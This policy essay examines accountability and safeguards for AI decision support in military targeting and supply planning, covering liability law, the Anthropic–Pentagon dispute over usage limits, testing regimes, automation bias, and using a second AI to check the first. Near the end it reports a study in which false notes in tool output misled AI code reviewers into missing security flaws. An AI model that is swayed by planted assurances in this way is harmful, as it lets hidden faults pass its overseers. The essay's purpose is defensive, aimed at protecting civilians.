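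Getting a state to pay is hard. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. Iran had sued at the International Court of Justice, partly under a 1955 treaty that the United States has since ended. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for certain harm caused by autonomous weapons without proof of an individual's criminal intent. Extending that idea to AI decision support would help the families of people killed by honest mistakes, although states would have to agree to it.

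According to Just Security, customary law also requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and Pentagon rules require both reporting and investigation. The Pentagon has still said nothing about its Minab findings, so the public cannot judge whether its inquiry was adequate.

### What suppliers answer for

Victims of a mistaken strike have little chance of winning damages from an American military supplier. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by relatives of Flight 655's passengers against the government and companies that helped build Aegis, because US law shields combat activities from such claims.

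Suppliers have another defence under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling about a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter. A contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This defence may be hard to apply to AI, because engineers can't specify everything a trained model will do with an unfamiliar image the way they can specify the size of an escape hatch.

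Contracts therefore matter more than lawsuits from victims. Palantir's statement after Minab leaves the customer responsible for the data and for finding errors in it. According to the Asser Institute's analysis, platforms of this kind include functions that flag old data, so using stale data would be a failure of configuration. Later reporting suggests that Maven gained at least some of its checks only after the strike. Investigators should find out who configured the flagging function if it existed before the strike, or who told staff to expect it if it didn't. A contract that lists the checks the software does not make would prevent this confusion.

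### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how far a supplier can limit the use of its model. The company's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

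In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions, partly because it thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

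Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no reasonable basis for one of the designations. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work.

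The California court stressed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. But Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. A company without access to a deployed model can still control the design of the next one, but the California court found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

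On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues against supplier limits on the grounds that armed forces face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how to fight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said the technology could not safely handle some uses. A supplier that knows its model is unreliable for a task has good reason to say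 so, and in some cases to refuse to sell it for that use.

Neither prohibition covered an AI recommendation that a person then approved, so the dispute leaves most questions about targeting advice unanswered. It does show that a supplier may know little about individual strikes. Anthropic can't reasonably be held responsible for failing to stop a strike it couldn't see, but it can be for what it told the Pentagon about Claude's weaknesses. If the Pentagon insists on deciding every lawful use, it is also responsible for checking whether the model is good enough for each one.

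### Recommendations from an ally

A commander may know even less about a recommendation that comes from another country. The Cove published an article in 2026 about an Australian officer who receives one. An ally supplied the model, and its intelligence staff spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The recommendation has a confidence score of 0.94, and the officer has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for a lawyer. The officer asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own.

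According to The Cove, Australian commanders answer to Australian law even when they use an ally's tool. It argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet explain how to meet that obligation for a recommendation the commander neither built nor reviewed and can't fully audit. Unlike the United States, Australia belongs to the International Criminal Court and has ratified Additional Protocol I, so an American analyst and an Australian commander working on the same strike can face different legal risks.

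The article proposes that officers read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data before approval. A second person with authority would review higher-risk strikes. The lawyer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and whether Australian rules allow the strike regardless of the ally's standard. These are good questions, but officers can't answer the one about independent evidence in 90 seconds if the ally has shared only a score. Australia would have to negotiate access to the evidence, or at least to test results, before a joint operation starts. Without that access, the commander may have to refuse, which The Cove reminds its readers they can do.

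It also recommends that Australia consider a new legal review when a supplier updates or replaces the model, and cites the Anthropic dispute as an example of how suddenly that can happen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Australian rules already require accountable officers to document each delegation and transfer of accountability. Those records can show who was entitled to approve a strike, but not whether an ally's recommendation was trustworthy.

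### When a supply plan fails

Supply errors mostly harm a force's own soldiers. If software sends a lorry over a bridge that can't hold it, the crew may die, but there is usually no attack on civilians and so no question of a war crime. The US military normally treats such a death as an accident. It can run a safety investigation, which protects witnesses' statements so that people speak freely, and a separate legal investigation that can support disciplinary action.

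If an enemy ambushes a convoy on a badly chosen road, commanders generally investigate the ambush as a combat loss. In March 2003 the US Army's 507th Maintenance Company took a wrong turn into the Iraqi city of Nasiriyah, where 11 of the 33 soldiers in the convoy died and seven became prisoners. The Army blamed a navigational error and cited the pace of operations, exhaustion and isolation. Today investigators would also need to know which route the software recommended, how old its threat reports were and whether the driver could have refused the route.

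The soldiers' families have few legal options. US courts generally don't let service members or their families sue the government for injuries connected with military service, and the supplier may be able to use the defence from the helicopter case. A safety inquiry may therefore be their best chance of an explanation.

Safety inquiries are good at finding causes because witnesses have less to fear. Armed forces could hold one after a strike that kills civilians, alongside a separate inquiry that can assign blame. The separate inquiry is needed because officers who knowingly ignored a warning shouldn't escape punishment by admitting it.

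### A duty for each role

Accountability works best when people know their duties before anything goes wrong. Each duty in the table belongs to the person best able to perform it. The law of armed conflict already imposes many of the duties listed for commanders and analysts, while those of developers and testers depend more on contracts and policy.

| Role | Duty | Failure to answer for |
|---|---|---|
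| Developer | Disclose known weaknesses and list the checks the software does not make | Hiding a weakness or letting users assume a check exists |
| Tester | Measure errors in the places and on the kinds of target where the force will use the software | Reporting a good result from easy conditions as if it applied everywhere |
| Data owner | Date each fact and make sure corrections reach every system that uses it | Leaving a known correction where target staff can't see it |
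| Analyst | Examine the evidence behind a recommendation and pass on doubts | Approving a score without looking at available evidence |
| Commander | Order feasible checks, set thresholds and refuse targets that remain too doubtful | Ignoring a warning or setting a pace that makes required checks impossible |
| Political leader | Fund enough reviewers, set realistic deadlines and publish the findings of inquiries | Cutting the checks and then blaming the officer who approved the strike |

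## Checks made before operations begin

Testers, data owners and political leaders can perform most of their duties before a war starts, when delay does little harm. Finding out who uses a building may take ten minutes at any time, but on the first night of a campaign those ten minutes could hold up an aircraft.

### Testing people and software together

Developers usually test a model by itself on a fixed set of images or questions. Shoker and Dorsey argue that armed forces need to test the model together with its data and screens, the people who operate it, the command structure and the pace of decisions. A model that does well on a benchmark may do much worse when it sends thousands of results to people who have seconds to consider each one. The big AI companies' own safety tests don't cover military decision support or the law of armed conflict.

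Shoker and Dorsey would also require states to prove that a system can operate lawfully before deploying it. A supporter of AI could object that nobody demands such proof from a human staff. The fairest response is to compare similar teams with and without the software. The Air Force did this in DASH 2, but it tested only how teams chose weapons, not whether they could tell a barracks from a school.

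A more useful test would use a region where the organisers know what every building was on a given date, such as a training area or a former battlefield. Teams would work full shifts with as many target nominations as they would expect in war, while a senior officer pressed them for more. The organisers would then cut some of the data feeds, add outdated records and plant decoys. Teams would alternate between working with and without AI, using a new region each time, so that differences in skill between teams didn't distort the comparison.

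The results might look like this for a region with 200 real targets. The figures are illustrative.

| | Targets approved | Wrong ones among them | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good data, team alone | 82 | 2 (2.4%) | 120 |
| Good data, team with AI | 163 | 3 (1.8%) | 40 |
| Bad data and decoys, team alone | 63 | 3 (4.8%) | 140 |
| Bad data and decoys, team with AI | 150 | 12 (8%) | 62 |

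With good data, the software doubles the number of real targets found and slightly lowers the error rate. With bad data, it still finds more than twice as many real targets as the team alone, but the team approves four times as many wrong ones. A commander who saw only the first two rows would have no reason to slow down when the data got worse.

The organisers should also record what happened to objections. If a captain spots a clinic and a colonel approves the strike anyway, the process has failed even though the captain reviewed the target well.

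Such a test has to be large. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes look harder. If 2% of nominations are wrong, a test of 1,000 nominations should contain only 20 errors. Reviewers who catch 14 of them score 70%, but their true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. With 5,000 nominations and 100 errors, the range for the same score is 60% to 78%. Reviewing 5,000 nominations would take the 50 round-the-clock teams in the earlier example a full day.

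### Preparing the records

Every target record needs one named office that is responsible for it and a last-checked date for each fact that could change.

A force can then decide when each kind of record expires. Rearranging the earlier formula for ageing records gives the time until confidence falls to a chosen minimum:

time to expiry = log(minimum ÷ confidence when recorded) ÷ log(1 − chance of change per period)

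The table uses the same illustrative rates of change as before, with a minimum of 90%.

| Record | Confidence when recorded | Chance of change | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway at an airfield | 95% | 1% a year | 5.4 years |
| Building occupied by a military unit | 95% | 10% a year | 6 months |
| Mobile launcher in a field | 95% | 20% an hour | 15 minutes |

An expired record should block a target nomination until someone checks the record. A warning is not enough, because commanders can bypass it, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. The block needn't stop urgent strikes on active threats, because a radar that is transmitting now, for example, provides fresh evidence.

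The rule is workable if staff spread the work out. If a list has 10,000 buildings and each record expires after six months, staff must make 20,000 checks a year. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 3,300 hours, or just over two teams each working 1,600 hours a year. Hard cases would take longer. Someone responsible for 500 expired records may change the dates without checking the buildings. Each new date should therefore come with the image or report that supports it, so that an auditor can check a sample.

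Analysts' notes, like the one about the Minab school, need a link to the target database. Software could compare each new note with nearby target records and suspend any record that the note seems to contradict until the record's owner responds. In a dense city, this would produce many irrelevant alerts. A language model could separate notes about a change in a building's use from notes about a passing car. It should send doubtful cases to the owner, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check.

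Every headquarters should read directly from one current version of the no-strike list. The list should record the outline of each protected site instead of a single point. If a place appears on both the target list and the no-strike list, it should stay protected until someone resolves the conflict. Aircraft that may lose contact need a dated copy on board.

As with supply planning, getting the data may be harder than writing the rules. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, and those teams could also run the tests described above.

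### Which records to check first

A force that starts with thousands of old records can't check them all at once. It could rank them by the harm that each minute of checking is likely to prevent:

priority = chance the record is wrong × people at risk × chance of a strike this month ÷ minutes to check

All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Record | Chance it is wrong | People at risk | Chance of a strike | Minutes | Priority |
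|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old barracks in a town | 30% | 100 | 50% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Warehouse beside a market | 10% | 40 | 20% | 10 | 0.08 |
| Old city headquarters, in no current plan | 30% | 200 | 1% | 20 | 0.03 |
| Radar on a remote hill | 5% | 2 | 90% | 10 | 0.009 |

The radar is checked last even though it is the target planners are most likely to strike. A staff that followed the commander's list of military priorities might check the radar first and never reach the barracks.

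"People at risk" has to mean the number of people who might be at a site if its record is wrong. The record of a barracks, for example, will list soldiers, so planners need to estimate how many civilians could have moved in, based on the neighbourhood.

The ranking changes with the war plan. If a new order raises the chance of a strike on the city headquarters from 1% to 80%, the headquarters' priority rises to 2.4 and it moves to the top of the backlog. Staff preparing for the assault on Iran received such an order only days before the war, so software that re-sorted the backlog immediately would have been useful.

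### The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme

The United States had begun to build a staff for this kind of preparation. Congress required a policy on civilian casualties in 2018, and the Pentagon published a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response action plan in August 2022. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, counted 133 actions that the plan required by September 2025.

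The Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for the work by the end of 2024, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report Revealing Violations*. The article's author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for the programme. Civilian environment teams mapped where people lived and which power, water and other services they relied on, so that planners could anticipate the effects of a strike beyond the blast. Red teams challenged the staff's assumptions, including whether a target was what the staff thought it was.

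Central Command brought analysts from both kinds of team into its targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The centre, which supported the commands with training and expertise, also found that military exercises everywhere lacked realistic civilians. It built Maven's civilian layer partly to fix this, because staff who train on maps without civilian sites get no practice at noticing places such as schools.

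The programme had serious weaknesses before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General found that the programme's steering committee did not specify until December 2024 which offices were responsible for each action. Testers found the planned database of civilian harm unusable. Only three of ten combatant commands could show that they had at least partly included civilians' surroundings in their operational plans.

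Hegseth began dismantling the programme in early 2025. In March, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that staff in the Pentagon's policy office for the programme had learned it would close. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he polled commanders on three options: a 65% staff cut, a small office in Washington or abolition. Nine chose the 65% cut, the option that preserved the most, and two asked to keep the whole programme. By the start of the Iran war, the staff had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

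At Central Command, the number fell from about ten people to one, according to Just Security. Defense One also reports that one person remained, but it gives the earlier figure as 16 and adds that the command had said it needed at least nine. The starting figures may differ because one counts authorised posts and the other counts the people in them.

The Pentagon has given several reasons. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant in February 2025. Hegseth later told senior officers there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general in December 2025 that the department was complying with the law because it had named a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. He added that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

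The argument about redundancy has some merit, because targeting officers and lawyers already have to protect civilians and may take less care if another office seems to be responsible for it. But Central Command told Hegseth's staff that the programme "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The DoD Inspector General also rejected Colby's legal argument, because the law assigns specific tasks to both the official and the centre.

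The staff cuts greatly reduced review capacity. At ten minutes a building, one person working a 12-hour day can check 72 buildings, so looking at 1,000 first-day targets in Iran would have taken one person two weeks. Ten people could have done it in under a day and a half. A full team might still have missed the school, since its members had other work and may not have seen the whole list.

The centre kept developing AI tools as its staff shrank. Wes Bryant, who used to run its assessments of civilian harm, says the centre now has "little to no influence" on operations (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). An AI assistant can speed up an analyst's work, but someone still has to keep the map current and persuade a general to abandon a target.

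In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. Defense One reports that this would restore staff at every regional command. But Colby said they would handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. If the team did only this work, it would not replace the analysts who checked targets beforehand.

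The United States then sent no delegation to a September meeting on civilian protection at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the group, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026). But Dutch policy and practice improved considerably in 2025, according to Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments*.

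### Training and certification

Before the cuts, the centre had trained 212 people in the basics of civilian protection. In June 2025 it also piloted a week-long course to certify the people who assess civilian harm. There is a good case for similar certificates for Maven operators and the commanders who approve their work.

An operator's exam could mix 20 wrong target nominations into several shifts of ordinary work and require the operator to catch at least 14. Someone who normally catches half of all errors would pass about 6% of the time, and someone who catches 80% would pass about 91% of the time. A written test on the software's menus wouldn't distinguish between these two operators.

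Commanders need a different exam that requires them to set a threshold, ask which options the software left out, and refuse a target while a superior is waiting for it. Certificates should expire after a long absence from the job or a major change to the software.

There is still little evidence that training prevents automation bias. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but the experiment couldn't show that their training was the reason. Joint Special Operations Command has nonetheless ordered training on cognitive bias as part of mission rehearsals, which at least ties the training to the missions people are preparing for. The Army reopened a red-team school in 2023, then stopped paying for its instructors.

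### Limits, updates and rehearsals

Test results should determine where a force may use a system. An approval might cover finding vehicles on open farmland in daylight, at no more than 300 nominations per shift for a staff of a certain size. It might exclude judging who occupies a building. If the force moved to a desert or the workload doubled, the staff would have to go back to slower methods until someone had tested the system in the new conditions. The screen should show these limits, since an officer on a night shift is unlikely to remember them from a manual.

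Software updates can make an approval out of date within days. In May 2026 the Air Force held a two-week experiment called MASH, in which operators gave developers immediate feedback on battle management tools, according to DefenseScoop. Crews get useful fixes sooner this way, but a tested version may be replaced within the same week.

A force can match the retest to the size of the change.

| Change | Retest before use |
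|---|---|
| Colours or layout | A short trial with a few operators, because layout affects what people notice |
| New data source | Checks on dates, duplicates and positions, then a sample of nominations |
| New threshold | The full set of stored test cases |
| New model | The stored cases, then a trial with complete teams |

Software can test a new version of a model on thousands of stored cases overnight. Developers shouldn't see all of the cases, or they may tune the model to pass them. If the new version makes no serious errors in 300 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the model is safe.

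When a system is updated, testers should compare the old and new versions' individual errors as well as their totals. If the old version gets 30 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, the new version may have fixed 22 old errors and added 12 that reviewers have never seen. Reviewers who have learned where the old version tends to fail need to know about the new errors. The force should also keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

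Staffs also need to rehearse without the AI system. Jamming or a cyberattack could cut off their access, and a dispute with a supplier, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, can remove a component at short notice. A rehearsal would show how many targets the staff can handle by hand. If they can manage 80 a day instead of 1,000, the commander should decide in advance which kinds of target come first. Otherwise the staff may try to keep up the old pace and skip the checks.

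### The cost of waiting for a test

Even quick retests will lag behind software that changes every week. Holding back some updates would leave a force fighting with known faults for longer. The sensible compromise is to install urgent security fixes at once and release changes that affect recommendations in batches large enough to leave time for proper testing.

A test also can't reproduce a war, because the enemy will invent decoys that the organisers didn't think of, and tired people who fear for their lives will behave differently from people in an exercise. Test results are therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a system, or a team with and without AI, than for predicting how many errors will occur in the next campaign. A force still has to measure errors once operations begin.

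The strongest objection to these checks is that delay can kill people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting new planning tools into command centres during real operations, so that users develop good practice and engineers learn what goes wrong. Users and engineers can learn some of this only in real operations.

Suppose a tool would save five lives a month and a proper test takes one month. If there is a 10% chance that the test will reveal a flaw that would otherwise kill 100 people, testing saves ten lives on average, while the delay loses five. Testing is not worthwhile if the chance is below 5%. These numbers are guesses, and commanders will usually have to guess too, but they can still see whether testing a tool for a particular use would save more lives than the delay would lose.

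Software that warns a base about incoming drones may save lives every week, and a false alarm usually just sends people to shelter. It could enter service after a few days of testing, while further tests continue. Software that nominates buildings as targets can run in the background at first, with staff recording its recommendations without acting on them and comparing them with their own. If the force isn't yet at war, delaying the software's use by a month for this causes no deaths.

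## Checks made at the moment of decision and afterwards

Some wrong recommendations will reach commanders during a war, however well a force tests its software and maintains its records. Commanders can't check every recommendation thoroughly, so they need a way to decide how much checking each one gets.

### Three levels of checking

Talbert proposes adding "friction", meaning deliberate pauses for judgment, where a mistake would be hardest to repair. A headquarters could apply this by asking how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how long staff could wait before the delay did real damage. The table gives the answers for three decisions.

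| | Incoming missile | Fixed building on a planned list | Supply reroute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the recommendation is wrong | The battery shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft | The strike kills civilians | The convoy drives into an ambush, or the guns run out of shells |
| Can anyone reverse it? | No | No | Usually, until the convoy reaches the danger |
| Time available | Seconds or a few minutes | Hours or days | Minutes or hours |
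| Checks | Read height, speed and heading again; look for friendly or civilian signals | Recent dated image, separate second source, no-strike list, estimate of civilian harm, legal advice | Age of the threat report, weak bridges, other convoys, a call to the battery |
| Who approves | The lieutenant or captain on duty, within limits a general set beforehand | A colonel, or a general if staff expect civilian deaths | The captain or major who controls convoy movements |
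| Default when time runs out | Fire if the object is still heading for something the battery protects and gives no friendly or civilian signal | Don't strike | If moving, stay on the approved road; if not, wait until the last useful departure time, then take the road someone checked most recently |

Armed forces set approval ranks separately for each operation, so the ranks here are suggestions. A general can't approve each shot at a missile, but can decide beforehand where a battery may fire and what an object must be doing before the battery fires at it. The default should apply only at the last moment when a shot would still work. The British inquiry into the Tornado thought a short wait would probably have saved the aircraft.

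The default has to be not to strike a building, so any that staff haven't had time to check stay off the day's list. A shortage of reviewers then gives the commander a reason to find more. If staff could strike unchecked buildings, the same shortage would make approval easier.

A senior officer's approval doesn't replace the checks, because experience may only partly protect against bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

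Staff will also be tempted to call every target urgent, because urgent targets get fewer checks. An officer who asks for the faster procedure should have to say what would be lost by waiting an hour. Headquarters can test these claims later by looking at "urgent" targets that no aircraft could reach for six hours. If few of them had moved or fired in that time, officers are overusing the label.

### Six safeguards and how they fail

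| Safeguard | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second source with separate data | Stale or mistaken records | Minutes or hours of collection | Both sources turn out to rely on the same record |
| A judgment recorded before the AI's answer appears | Errors that reviewers would accept once they saw the answer | A full assessment of every case | Reviewers enter a guess to reach the next screen |
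| Dates and contrary evidence on the screen | Old facts and alternatives the software ranked lower | Reading time | Tired people stop reading them |
| A cap on approvals per reviewer per hour | Hasty approvals during a rush | Fewer strikes or more reviewers | Reviewers wait for the clock without using the time |
| A named person who can stop the strike | Late changes, such as a bus arriving | Some lost targets | The person can't reach the crew, or fears for their career |
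| Warnings that need a written reason to dismiss | Known problems that staff would skip | A minute or two per warning | Frequent warnings lead to copied reasons |

To find out whether a second source is independent, staff need to ask who observed the target, when, and which records that person used. A report from last week may describe a building as a barracks only because its author looked it up in the target database. That report adds no new evidence, even though it is more recent than the database entry. An image from yesterday showing soldiers at the door would be new evidence.

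The best recent experiment on recording a judgment before seeing AI advice comes from teacher training. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave student teachers in China 12 classroom problems, half with good AI advice and half with misleading advice. One group chose an answer before seeing the advice, and another saw the advice first.

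| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer despite misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The one-point difference with good advice could easily be due to chance, but it would matter if it were real, because most military recommendations are probably right. If 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, judging first would prevent about three of the mistakes that bad advice causes (16.2% of 20) and add about ten when the advice is good (1% of 980). Judging first would still be worthwhile for strikes on buildings, because with the depot's figures from the rule for one more check, the three prevented mistakes are worth about 3,240 units and the ten lost targets about 196. For a supply reroute, where the two kinds of mistake may do similar harm, it could make things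 worse.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, diagnostic scores did not differ significantly between those who used AI for a first opinion and those who used it for a second. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three measures meant to force independent thought failed to reduce AI-induced bias in judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Medicine and aviation have long used such measures, and checklists there serve the same purpose. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective ones frustrating and cumbersome. A headquarters should therefore save them for irreversible decisions.

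Talbert would show the analyst the software's recommendation from the start but hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment. Yan's results support hiding both until then. Talbert also wants the approving officer to state in one sentence why this target qualifies now, and wants someone other than the person who found the target to approve it. He accepts that small units may not have enough people for this.

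The form for recording a first judgment needs a "can't tell" option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people shown AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. A reviewer who looks at a plain roof and answers "can't tell" has done the job well, and the answer should prompt a search for more evidence.

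Extra information on the screen helps only if people can use it quickly. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A dated picture of a playground makes checking that easy, but a paragraph explaining a score of 0.94 probably doesn't. Acting on a doubt also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Reminding people that the software can be wrong may help a little too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in a medical context in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

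The evidence for a cap on approvals is weaker. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, and that the answer may depend on the task. But regardless of how time pressure affects bias, a reviewer can do at most six ten-minute checks in an hour. With a cap of six approvals an hour, 1,000 approvals need about 167 reviewer-hours, or about 21 reviewers for an eight-hour shift. A commander with seven reviewers can see immediately that the list is about three times too long. The cap should count only approvals, so that refusing a target doesn't use up any of a reviewer's allowance.

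The person with power to stop a strike should have no stake in how many strikes are carried out, and should stay in contact with the crew until the weapon hits or can no longer be diverted. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends a similar check for doctors, a "diagnostic time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with what clinicians find at the bedside. Likewise, a drone operator who sees washing on a line outside a supposed command post should be able to pause the strike.

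Warnings are easy to overuse. If 400 of 1,000 targets carry a warning and each written reason takes two minutes, staff will spend more than 13 hours writing reasons, and many will paste in "military necessity". *Who Does What?* cites research in which doctors developed "alert fatigue" and measures meant to make people think worsened automation bias. If expired building records already block strikes, staff can keep warnings for less certain problems, such as a new wall or a second entrance. A different officer should read the reasons each day and find out why any keep recurring.

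### Using a second AI to check the first

Software doesn't get tired, so a headquarters short of reviewers may want a second AI to check the first one's recommendations. This helps more if the two make different mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of wrong target nominations and another accepts 5%. Both will accept 0.5% if their errors are independent, but 5% if the second model makes only mistakes that the first also makes.

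Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

share of wrong claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies those figures to 1,000 wrong nominations.

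| The two models' errors | Wrong nominations that both accept |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5 |
| Correlated as in different families | 22 |
| Correlated as in the same family | 29 |
| Overlapping as much as possible | 50 |

Buying the second model from another company therefore helps much less than it would if the models were independent. In the tests, it made almost no difference. Pairs from one family accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The accuracy of each model mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

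Adding more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

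Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Staff could ask both models whether a building is in military use, and separately whether it is not. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. But this wouldn't catch an error caused by an outdated record. Models that rely on the same old entry will consistently answer that the building is a barracks, no matter how many models staff ask.

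A second AI can still be useful when the material it reviews contains the error. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 85. Two reviews by the other company's model did nearly as well, so the gain may have come from that model's skill rather than from using two different models. Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, and about 70% of the faults these reviewers reported didn't match a planted error, although some may have been real. People would have to sort through all the reported faults.

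Doctors also did better when given a warning based on other models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of them with serious errors deliberately placed in the AI's advice. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

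An AI checker may also accept false assurances too readily. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked AI models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from a code-checking program, some of them deliberately false. Notes that falsely said the code contained a safety check lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, partly because the models looked for the check and found it. Instructions to be careful didn't reliably help. Using a separate query to test each note against the code first raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

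"No match on the no-strike list" is the same kind of assurance. The second AI should therefore get a recent image without the first AI's label or score, and a narrow task such as listing any signs of civilian use. Maven's new ability to reassess the intelligence on a target could work this way if analysts supply fresh evidence. A person should review any disagreement between the two systems. The human check shouldn't be shorter when they agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

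### Seeded-error tests during operations

Airport security provides a precedent for measuring reviewers while they work. On many X-ray machines, software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the scan of a real bag. The machine records whether the screener spots the threat, then reveals that it was fake.

A headquarters could plant false nominations among real ones in the same way. It would need a small control team that knows which ones are false. The system would have to remove each false nomination as soon as the reviewer decides on it, before it could reach the commander or a firing unit. The software that sends fire orders should also refuse any planted nomination, in case the removal fails. Reviewers should know that tests occur, but not when. The control team should plant some valid targets too, or reviewers could score perfectly by refusing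 everything.

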